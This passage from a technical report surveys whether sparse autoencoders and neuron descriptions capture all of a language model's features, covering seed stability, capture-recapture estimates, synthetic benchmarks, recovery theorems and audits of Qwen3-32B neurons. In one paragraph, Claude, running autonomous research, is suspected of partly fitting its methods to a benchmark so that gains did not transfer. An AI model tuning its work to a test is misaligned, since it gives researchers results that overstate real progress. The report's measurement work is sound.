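| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

By 25 to 50 million tokens, the smaller runs' reconstructions preserved the model's predictions about as well as the reference's did. Two dictionaries can therefore perform about equally well on this measure while sharing fewer than a third of their latents. These figures may even overstate the overlap between independently initialized runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same random weights.

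Although the trend in the table is upwards, more data may not make the runs agree completely. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of latents that almost never recurred fell at first but then levelled off at about 8%.

### Different directions in the same subspace

A latent may fail to recur because the next run misses the part of the activations it represents, or because that run describes the same part using different directions. For example, a position on a map can be given as distances north and east, or as distances north-east and north-west. Both pairs of directions cover the whole map, but each direction is at least 45 degrees from both directions in the other pair. A matching rule that requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.71 would therefore find no matches between the two pairs.

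Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The directions of the unstable latents were concentrated in a subspace, a smaller set of dimensions within the full space, and the subspace from one run closely approximated those from other runs. By their measure, it still took up about 60% of the dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable latents, so the runs agreed more loosely than if they had found the same latents.

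Gerasimov and colleagues then built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 of the features directions spread through the whole space and confined the other 20 to a single plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time and matched the true directions poorly, although the runs found similar planes. The experiment shows that crowding features into a few dimensions is enough to produce unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that crowding explains every unstable latent in a real model.

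In the artificial example, the 20 features existed, but the autoencoders failed to separate them. A real model might have no preferred directions within such a subspace, in which case no run's directions would be wrong.

### Estimating the total from two runs

In capture-recapture, ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. Applying this method to features is only an illustration, but it helps show what we can and can't learn from the overlap between runs.

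Suppose that two runs find 1,000 features each and have 300 in common. The second run found 30% of the features that the first run had found. If it also found 30% of all features, its 1,000 features are 30% of the total:

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{1000\times1000}{300}\approx 3{,}333$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of features found in each run, and *m* is the number found in both. Together the two runs found 1,000 + 1,000 − 300 = 1,700 different features, or 51% of the estimated total.

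The estimate assumes that every feature is equally easy to find. Imagine instead that a model has 1,000 common features, each with a 50% chance of turning up in a run, and 5,000 rare ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, a run finds 500 of each kind, which makes 1,000. Two runs share 250 common features and 50 rare ones, which makes 300. The data look exactly the same, but the true total is 6,000, and the two runs have found 28% of it. In general, if the true total is *N* and feature *i* has probability $p_i$ of turning up in each run, the estimate comes out near

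$$\hat N\approx N\,\frac{(\text{average of }p_i)^2}{\text{average of }p_i^2}\;\le\; N$$

The two sides are equal only if all the probabilities are the same. Features that the method can never find have a probability of zero and don't affect the estimate, so it would still be 3,333 if the model had another million of them.

Latents that are artefacts of one run push the estimate the other way. If 400 of each run's 1,000 latents are artefacts that never recur, each run has found only 600 real features, and 300 of these appear in both runs. The estimated total is then 600 × 600 / 300 = 1,200 features, of which the two runs together have found 900, or 75%.

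Paulo and Belrose's data show that this matters. If each of their latents had a 42% chance of recurring in any other run, the share with no counterpart in eight other runs would be 0.58⁸, or about 1%. The actual share was about 35%. Some latents therefore recur far more reliably than others, but this alone doesn't tell us whether the ones that don't recur are rare features or artefacts. Uneven recurrence probably makes the total too low, and counting artefacts probably makes it too high, both by unknown amounts.

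The calculation also requires features to stay the same from run to run. In a plane with no preferred directions, each run can find different directions, and the number counted as distinct depends on the matching threshold. At most 7 directions in a plane can have pairwise similarities below 0.7, and at most 13 can have pairwise similarities below 0.9. By pooling enough runs, we could reach either number without learning how many features the model has.

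### Agreement, disagreement and verified finds

The runs in Gerasimov and colleagues' study disagree too much for any one of them to have listed all the model's features. Some latents come back in half of the 96 runs and have no close match in the rest. A latent that recurs this often is not an accident of one seed, so it is hard to believe that every run found all the real features and that the runs differ only in their artefacts. The runs without a match might represent the same information along other directions, but then their dictionaries would be equally good lists of the model's features, and no single run's dictionary could be called the complete list.

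Agreement between searches is much weaker evidence that they found every feature. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of 3,072 latents trained on GPT-2 small with different seeds, 94% of the latents had a close match. (Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference from their own results to smaller dictionaries and a different type of autoencoder.) Yet the next larger dictionary, with 6,144 latents, contained novel latents that reduced the smaller dictionary's error when added to it. The small dictionaries agreed because they had all found much the same common features and missed much the same rare ones.

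Autoencoders can also agree because they share settings. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the original Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed, so matches between those autoencoders may be partly due to the shared seed.

A verified discovery doesn't depend on whether a repeated search finds the same feature. If a second dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had no "rabbit" latent, that would lower the second dictionary's recall, but Lindsey and colleagues' experiment on the model would still be valid.

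But the evidence from an intervention doesn't automatically carry over to a similar-looking latent in another run. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two models that process images. Li removed a latent's contribution, separately removed that of its partner from another seed, and compared the changes δ and δ′ in the model's output. A pair passed if

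$$\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\le 0.25$$

which means that the difference between the two changes was at most half as large as the first change. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of pairs passed, and none did when Li shuffled the partners. Every latent in the test had a partner, however poor, so some failures are unsurprising. Even so, two latents can point in nearly the same direction but fire on different parts of an image. A researcher who retrains the autoencoder and finds a promising match should therefore run the intervention again.

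## Theorems and synthetic tests where the true features are known

Researchers can count exactly how many features a method misses if they make the data themselves, because they then know every true feature. They choose a set of directions, decide how often each will be active, and add up the active ones to produce artificial activations. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these activations and count how many of the chosen directions have a closely matching latent. Dividing this count by the total number of chosen directions gives the method's recall.

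These synthetic data follow the linear representation hypothesis exactly, but a language model's activations may not. A method that misses features in synthetic data is unlikely to find them all in a real model. Success is weaker evidence about how the method would do on a real model, which may have far more features, some of which may not be directions.

### Too few active latents

Training a sparse autoencoder requires choosing how many latents can be active at once, and nobody knows the right number for a real model. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested what happens when the number is wrong. Its synthetic data had five features at right angles to one another, each active 40% of the time, so two were active on average. One feature tended to be active with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an average of two active latents learned all five features perfectly.

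They started another autoencoder at the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active latents on average. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the four other features each gained a component of the first feature's direction. When the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, that component was negative. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might therefore include a small negative component of the direction for Harry Potter.

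A simplified case shows why training prefers the mixture. Take two features, *a* and *b*, with directions of length 1 at right angles, and allow one active latent per input. If both features are present, a correct dictionary can rebuild only one of them, which leaves a squared error of 1. Now tilt the latent for *a* towards *b*, so that it points along *a* + *tb*. The errors become

$$\text{both present: }\frac{(1-t)^2}{1+t^2}\qquad\qquad\text{only }a\text{ present: }\frac{t^2}{1+t^2}$$

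For a small tilt, the error on the left falls by about 2*t*, while the right one rises by only *t*², so if the features ever occur together, some tilt lowers the average error. With *t* = 0.5, both errors are 0.2. If *b* is present in half of the inputs that contain *a*, the average error on those inputs falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that if the number of active latents is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. They also ran a larger test with 50 features, about 11 of them active at a time. An autoencoder limited to 5 active latents had an error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary under the same limit had an error of 4.88, so a researcher choosing between them by reconstruction error would reject the correct one.

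Allowing too many active latents did less harm than allowing too few. With 18 active latents, many were still correct, but with 5, every latent mixed features together. These are easy cases, with features at right angles and fewer features than dimensions, so superposition can't explain the failures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that latents are least similar to one another when the number of active latents is right. Based on this, they think most commonly used autoencoders have too few active latents.

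### Rare features and common combinations

Till (2024) argued in a forum post, *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, that an autoencoder can also use latents for combinations of common features and leave a rare feature without one. Suppose a model has two common features and one rare one, and an autoencoder has three latents. The autoencoder could learn one latent per feature, or it could learn one for each common feature alone and a third for the two together. The second solution needs only one active latent when both common features are present, which lowers the sparsity penalty, but it produces a large error whenever the rare feature appears.

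The loss function from the start of the report shows when this is worthwhile. If λ is 0.2, the features are at right angles, and each has strength 1 when present, then a latent for the pair lowers the loss by about 0.107 each time the two common features occur together. A latent for the rare feature lowers it by 0.81 each time that feature occurs. Training therefore favours the latent for the pair if the pair is more than about 7.6 times as common as the rare feature.

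A fourth latent might solve the problem, but Till points out that it could also represent a different mixture of the same two features if their proportions vary. This resembles Michaud and colleagues' worry about common features that take up more and more latents. Till suggested penalising latents that point in similar directions. A commenter tried this on a one-layer model and found that the reconstruction score fell only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.828, but did not test whether the penalty helped find rare features.

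Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, later measured how many rare features sparse autoencoders miss. They planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and of active latents. The features' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to about 1 in 300,000. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Every type still explained about 71% of the variance.

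The rare features went missing, as Till had predicted, but the cause may be different. For instance, some would have appeared too rarely to learn from. Frequency also can't explain every failure. When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which differs only in sharing its limit across a batch of inputs, recovered 3.

This test is unusually crowded. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a neighbour with a cosine similarity of about 0.35. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose about 0.15 for their benchmark, described below, because they estimate that a billion features would cause that much crowding in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. The low recovery rates are therefore good evidence that a dictionary can reconstruct its inputs reasonably well and still have very poor recall, but they don't measure the recall of real dictionaries.

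### A benchmark with 16,384 features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test meant to resemble language models more closely. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 are active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies, in which a narrow feature can be active only if a broader one is. The recommended dictionary has 4,096 latents, too few to give each feature its own, because dictionaries for real models are probably also too small.

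Each latent's score was its F1 as a detector of the planted feature it matched best. F1 combines precision and recall and equals 1 when both are perfect. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, scored highest among the autoencoders at about 0.88, even though their reconstructions were poor. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which select their active latents one at a time, had the best reconstructions but poor latents. Linear probes trained on the correct labels averaged 0.97.

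A high F1 here is little evidence of completeness, because F1 is averaged over latents rather than features, so a planted feature with no latent doesn't lower it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data and assumes that such dictionaries learn roughly the 4,096 most common of the 16,384 features. On that assumption, a dictionary with a perfect F1 would have found about a quarter of the features.

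In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 work on the benchmark with occasional guidance. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97 within about two days, and the average similarity between latents and planted directions rose from 0.78 to 0.84. That similarity may not go much higher with 4,096 latents, since a decoder of that size reached only about 0.87 when Chanin gave it the true feature strengths.

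It is unclear whether these gains carry over to language models. One of the most successful changes seemed to break autoencoders trained on real activations, and Chanin suspects that Claude had partly adapted its methods to this particular benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also acknowledge that nobody knows how to set the number of features or the strength of their correlations to match a real model. A method can do well on every synthetic test and still fail on real models if they have a property that no one has thought to simulate.

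### The atomic theory

A theorem can cover every dataset that meets its assumptions, so it doesn't depend on the settings of one simulation. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg assume that a model has a definite set of features and derive what autoencoders should then find. They start from a single postulate:

$$f(x)=A\,z(x)\quad\text{for every text }x$$

This is the linear representation hypothesis in matrix form, with *f*(*x*) as the model's representation of the text. The columns of *A* are the *M* feature directions, each of length 1, and *z*(*x*) lists the features' strengths. No strength is negative, and at most *K* are nonzero for any text. They call these features atomic.

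The directions must also keep different combinations of features apart. For some fixed number γ above zero, and every list *v* with at most 2*K* nonzero entries, they require

$$\lVert Av\rVert\ge\gamma\lVert v\rVert$$

The difference between two lists of *K* strengths has at most 2*K* nonzero entries, so the condition ensures that different lists never produce the same representation, even though there are many more features than dimensions.

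The uniqueness theorem concerns alternative dictionaries that rebuild every representation exactly. It assumes that every set of *K* features occurs together, at sufficiently varied strengths. Under that assumption, no alternative can use fewer than *K* directions per text. An alternative with the same *M* and *K* is the original dictionary in a different order. An alternative with fewer than *M* directions must use at least 2*K* of them on some text. The theorem allows larger alternatives that use *K* or more directions per text, such as the original dictionary with redundant combinations added.

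Peng, Kleinberg and Garg illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word as long as the two always appear together. But to describe a tree on its own, the person would have to say something like "nosidewalk sidewalktree", two words instead of one. To prove the theorem, they link each atomic feature to the rival directions needed to rebuild it. If the rival uses fewer than 2*K* directions per text, they can pair every atomic feature with one of its linked directions without using any direction twice, so the rival has at least *M* directions.

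The assumption about combinations is hard to satisfy. For example, no word starts with both A and B, so if a model has features for first letters, some of its features never occur together. The theorem is also about perfect reconstruction, but real dictionaries leave some error.

### Which features a small dictionary finds

The recovery principle drops both requirements. It covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every feature and rebuild the activations only approximately. Let $p_i$ be the prevalence of feature *i*, meaning the share of training texts on which it is active. Number the features from most to least prevalent, and let *T*(*m*) be the summed prevalence of all those beyond the *m*-th:

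$$T(m)=\sum_{j=m+1}^{M}p_j$$

A dictionary with *m* latents is then guaranteed to recover feature *i* if

$$p_i\ge C\,T(m)$$

The constant *C* depends on *K*, on how accurate the match must be and on some properties of the data, but not on *m* or *M*. A feature is recovered if some latent points in nearly the same direction and is active on nearly the same texts. Suppose five features have prevalences of 50%, 20%, 10%, 1% and 1%, and *C* is 5. For a dictionary of three latents, *T*(3) is 2%, so the guarantee covers features with a prevalence of at least 5 × 2% = 10%, which are the first three.

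The theorem requires the autoencoder to use the correct *K* and to have an error within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Each feature must also sometimes occur without each of the others.

The proof first bounds the learned dictionary's error. A dictionary that kept the *m* most prevalent atomic features would make errors only on texts containing one of the others, so its average error would be at most a constant times *T*(*m*). The learned dictionary is nearly optimal, so its error can't be much larger. So if feature *i* is much more prevalent than *T*(*m*), the learned dictionary must have low error on most texts that contain feature *i*.

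Next, take one set of *K* atomic features that the dictionary rebuilds well. As their strengths vary, the representations fill a *K*-dimensional region. The dictionary could use many different sets of latents across this region. But nearby representations must have similar strengths, so within a small enough part of the region it uses a single set of *K* latents. Those latents must span almost the same *K* dimensions as the atomic features.

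Finally, all the well-rebuilt sets that contain feature *i* have only that feature in common. The matching sets of latents also have just one latent in common, and it must point in nearly the same direction as feature *i*.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg proved restricted versions of the theorems and used AI to prove the final versions. They provide proofs checked in Lean, a language for verifying mathematics.

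### How many features the theorem guarantees

Suppose that prevalence follows a power law, so that $p_i$ is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ with α greater than 1, and that *M* is very large. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

$$T(m)\approx\frac{m}{\alpha-1}\,p_m\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad i\;\le\;\left(\frac{\alpha-1}{C}\right)^{1/\alpha}m^{\,1-1/\alpha}$$

With α = 2, the guaranteed number of features is the square root of *m*/*C*, or about 362 divided by the square root of *C* for a dictionary of 131,072 latents. Doubling the guaranteed number takes four times as many latents, so the guaranteed features make up a smaller share of a larger dictionary.

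The theorem establishes only that some suitable *C* exists. With *K* = 8, the steps in the published proof make *C* larger than 10¹⁹⁰. At that value, the guarantee doesn't cover even the most common feature for any dictionary that anyone could build. The theorem describes how recovery should grow with dictionary size, but it can't certify a particular dictionary.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg call the guarantee fairly weak and find that, in simulations, trained autoencoders recover a much larger share of the features than it ensures. Their simulated data had 4,096 true features in 512 dimensions, with exactly 8 active at a time, and they trained TopK dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 latents on it. When the number of active latents was correct and the feature frequencies followed one realistic-looking distribution, about 94% to 96% of the latents in each smaller dictionary had a latent with a similar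 activation pattern in every larger one. Setting the number of active latents far too low sharply reduced that percentage, in line with *Sparse but Wrong*.

These results look much better than those of Korznikov and colleagues, but the task was easier because the planted directions overlapped less than half as much and fewer were active at once. All the autoencoders were also of the type that had done best in Korznikov and colleagues' test.

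### Three predictions tested on embedding models

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested the theory on two text-embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on embeddings of about 90 million texts.

If small dictionaries recover the most prevalent features, larger dictionaries should contain those features too. The match rate of about 70% mentioned earlier for dictionaries of 4,096 latents came from comparing the latents' directions. Comparing the texts on which latents were active gave 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron. As the theory predicts, more prevalent latents were more likely to reappear in larger dictionaries, although this relationship was weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

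Dictionaries trained on different texts should also share the features that are common in both. The 26% to 59% overlap is between dictionaries with 16,384 latents, trained on five collections of texts. Some collections had no datasets in common, such as one built from Wikipedia and another built without it. Principal components fitted to the same collections overlapped by at most 15%, and usually by about 1%, so similar overall statistics alone are unlikely to explain the overlap between dictionaries.

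The remaining prediction is that a broad feature may disappear as a dictionary grows, then return as it grows further. Suppose that a model has features for pets, dogs and cats. A dictionary with one latent for them will learn a mixture that is active for every pet. With two latents, the best dictionary learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent is active for all pets. With three, it can have one for each feature. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove a version of the recovery principle for such families, in which a large enough dictionary recovers the activation patterns of the broad feature and both narrow ones.

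They looked for this in three hierarchies: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the classification of species. For each category, they chose the best single latent using half the data and measured its F1 on the other half. At every level, the average F1 was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries. In the Gemini dictionaries, the best latent for words starting with A shows a broad feature returning. The last three columns give its recall on some of those words.

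| Latents | Active per text | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The largest dictionary also had four times as many active latents, which alone could explain the recovery. When Peng, Kleinberg and Garg gave the smaller dictionaries 128 active latents too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that feature splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active latents. Chanin and colleagues had found that absorption was worse in larger dictionaries. This result is more hopeful, because it suggests that some of the holes in broad latents come from a setting that researchers can change.

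### Are the features arbitrary?

Leask and colleagues argued that latents are neither a complete list nor atomic. Differences between training runs seem to support the stronger claim that latents are arbitrary products of the training settings, but the atomic theory can explain these differences even if the model has a single true set of features. On this theory, each dictionary learns the most common features in its own training data and uses its remaining capacity for mixtures. For example, one latent in a Gemini dictionary of 4,096 latents was active for mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had separate latents for these.

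The fact that some latents recur across dictionary sizes and datasets is good evidence that not all latents are arbitrary. It is weaker evidence that the recurring ones are atomic. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg treat the latents of their largest dictionary as atomic features when they break down latents from the smaller ones, so their analysis can't show whether those features could be divided further. A theory in which common features are stable but rare ones have no definite identity would also predict much of what they found. Comparing trained models with random ones, as Gerasimov and colleagues did, would help show how much of the stability comes from what the model learned.

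The results may also not carry over to the models that most interpretability researchers study. An embedding model produces one vector per text, whereas a chatbot computes new activations at every layer for every token. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg call such activations the natural next test. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) studied language models, but with a different definition of an atom. On average, more than 99.8% of its atoms met the conditions for a unique sparse description, compared with 68.2% of the features from existing dictionaries. Autoencoders recovered the atoms reliably only above a critical size.

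### Rare features come last

When a dictionary has as many latents as the model has features, *T*(*m*) is zero, and the recovery principle's condition holds for every feature that occurs in the training data. In theory, an autoencoder would then find all of them, which is encouraging for completeness claims. But current practice is far from these circumstances, since the error would have to be zero, the number of active latents would have to be right, and nobody knows *M*.

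Below that size, the theory predicts that rare features are recovered last. With α = 2, *T*(*m*) is roughly proportional to 1/*m*, so the lowest prevalence the guarantee covers is roughly inversely proportional to dictionary size. Templeton and colleagues measured the same kind of relation in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, although the match depends on the exponent chosen.

Prevalence here is measured in the autoencoder's training data, so adding text on a topic should help recover that topic's rare features, but only if the researcher knows which topic to pick. A feature that is active only on a secret password has zero prevalence in any dataset without the password, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a dictionary of any size to find it.

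## Describing every neuron in a model

Researchers can count the neurons in a language model, although nobody knows how many features it has. These neurons are the hidden units of the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 64 MLP layers with 25,600 neurons each, or about 1.6 million in all. Because the total is known, a claim to have described every neuron has a definite meaning, and a researcher can say exactly how many remain.

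A model has a fixed set of neurons, so two teams studying the same model are studying the same units, even if they describe them differently. This makes recall over neurons easy to calculate. A learned dictionary has no such fixed total, because the researcher chooses its size and training with another seed gives a different list. It is much less clear that describing every neuron would mean finding every feature.

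In a model like Qwen3-32B, each neuron computes a single number, *a*, from its input *x*, and adds a direction *w* to the model's internal state in proportion to it:

$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x),\qquad \text{contribution}=a\,w$$

Training sets *g*, *u* and *w*, which then stay the same for every input. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so the left-hand factor acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the right-hand factor can have either sign, so the neuron adds a positive or negative multiple of *w*. Each sign is a neuron pole. The two poles can have different effects, so it makes sense to count them separately. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million poles.

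### The case for going back to neurons

Interpretability researchers first studied individual neurons but mostly gave up on them because many seemed polysemantic, meaning that one neuron did several unrelated jobs. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, became the leading explanation for this. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence. He presents the argument as a working hypothesis.

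The essay contrasts two approaches to interpretability. A researcher can look at a network's own neurons and circuits, propose explanations and test them by experiment, or start from a hypothesised list of features and train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to extract them all. Cammarata accepts that a second model may be unavoidable if the network really is tangled, but doesn't think the network is.

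The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the early image-recognition model InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Another standard example was a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

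InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to an architecture that overloaded the later layers, and says weak tools made the problem worse. In a model with the same size and training data but ordinary architectural improvements, he finds 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things.

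The retraining results are probably the strongest evidence here, because a network that uses superposition when it has too few neurons should have started mixing unrelated things at the small sizes. But the results are for image classifiers, and they don't overturn the toy-model experiments, in which small networks did use superposition.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. If the last range holds across the whole model, that is between 66,000 and 131,000 poles.

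In an earlier survey, a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, only 5,203 of them (1.7%) got an explanation that captured more than half the variance. That test was numerical, whereas "one main job" is a judgement about meaning. The rise from 1.7% to 90% therefore reflects newer models, better tools and a looser criterion, and we can't tell from the two figures alone how much each contributed.

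The 90% figure also depends on which weak activations the auditor counts. Cammarata gives the example of a Titanic neuron that activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Counting those activations gives the neuron more jobs, though related ones. The audit tool can also wrongly report unrelated jobs. It looked only at the preceding text, so it missed that the Titanic neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He doesn't think the exact score matters much, but kept one in the essay because early reviewers felt unanchored without it.

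Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns during training to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only at the end of training might think it was polysemantic. Such explanations are risky because a person can connect almost any two concepts in a few steps. Watching the neuron change during training, as he did, is a better check than finding a plausible story afterwards. Another check would be to test whether people can tell the real combinations of things a neuron detects from shuffled ones.

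*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports several responses from critics, which came within days. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that did not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Cammarata replied that some people had taken the claims too far, and that the news had limits and was not a full solution.

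Hilton's 0.01% is a share of a model's workings and Cammarata's 90% is a share of its neuron poles, so both figures could be right. Someone can know that a neuron responds to the Titanic without knowing how the model uses that neuron to answer a question about shipwrecks.

### Testing the descriptions

Three weeks later, Goodfire published measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). This kind of model divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few experts.

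They first tested whether weak activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each token to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This partly justifies describing neurons by their strong activations, as the audit had done.

To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. They then grouped these small circuits into modes, each corresponding to one computational function. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

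AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested. Given only a description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also guess the neuron's activation on each token. When the neuron was strongly active, these guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. The researchers could also use the descriptions to produce text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus.

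Random text is an easy comparison. A description that said only "US states" might do almost as well as "Colorado", because few random passages mention any state. The simulation test is harder to pass with a vague description, since it requires predicting the activation on each token.

Tigges and colleagues also include random-direction baselines. These matter because people in the BERT experiment found patterns in random directions about as often as in the model's own coordinates. Good scores for neurons are evidence that neurons are special only to the extent that random directions do worse on the same tests.

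### The sparsity result in other models

All of those sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measured how many neurons each model must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The table gives the results for dense models, which have no router and use all their neurons on every token.

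| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed still rises because the total grows faster than the share falls. Even with a perfect description of every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model, a person would have to consider 286,000 active neurons for each token. A particular behaviour may involve far fewer. inneratom-ai credits researchers at Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be small and faithful to the model.

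Goodfire's figure of 7.8% of active neurons also excludes a shared expert that processes every token, which the test did not alter. With that expert included, inneratom-ai calculates that the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12% for the same loss.

The neurons may look clean partly because the router chooses which tokens reach them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked selective because their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but this held only among the tokens the router sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

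These results limit the sparsity claim but don't test the 90% figure, because a model could use many neurons per token even if each neuron had only one job. As of late November 2026, inneratom-ai was planning a labelling study to test that figure.

### What a description can miss

One neuron in the Goodfire paper represents Colorado but also has a rare mode in which it activates on tornadoes. If tornadoes accounted for 1% of its activations, a researcher who read 100 random activations would have a 37% chance of seeing no tornado, and the label "Colorado" would then look correct. Tigges and colleagues did find this mode, so their methods can detect at least some rare modes.

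A high detection score wouldn't rule out such a gap. Suppose that half of the test passages activate the neuron and half are random. A description with 95% accuracy could be right about all the random passages and still miss 10% of the activating ones. For a list of features, the omission matters only if no other neuron's description covers tornadoes. It is more serious for someone who wants to know everything this neuron does.

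How rare a mode appears also depends on the text examined. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate behaviour in new situations, and asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used. testingthewaters proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), and on patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. The researchers did use the descriptions to produce text that activated neurons more strongly than the corpus did, which is some evidence that the descriptions work on new inputs. But text produced from a description is unlikely to reveal a mode that the description leaves out.

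Some descriptions leave out what a neuron does to the output because they cover only what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B whose negative pole adds the name "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John, so someone searching a list of such descriptions for "John" would miss the neuron even though it is listed.

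Neurons can also seem more focused on a single concept when we look at their outputs. Passwords and Gospels are unrelated inputs, but the neuron makes the same contribution to the output in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

### Features spread over many neurons

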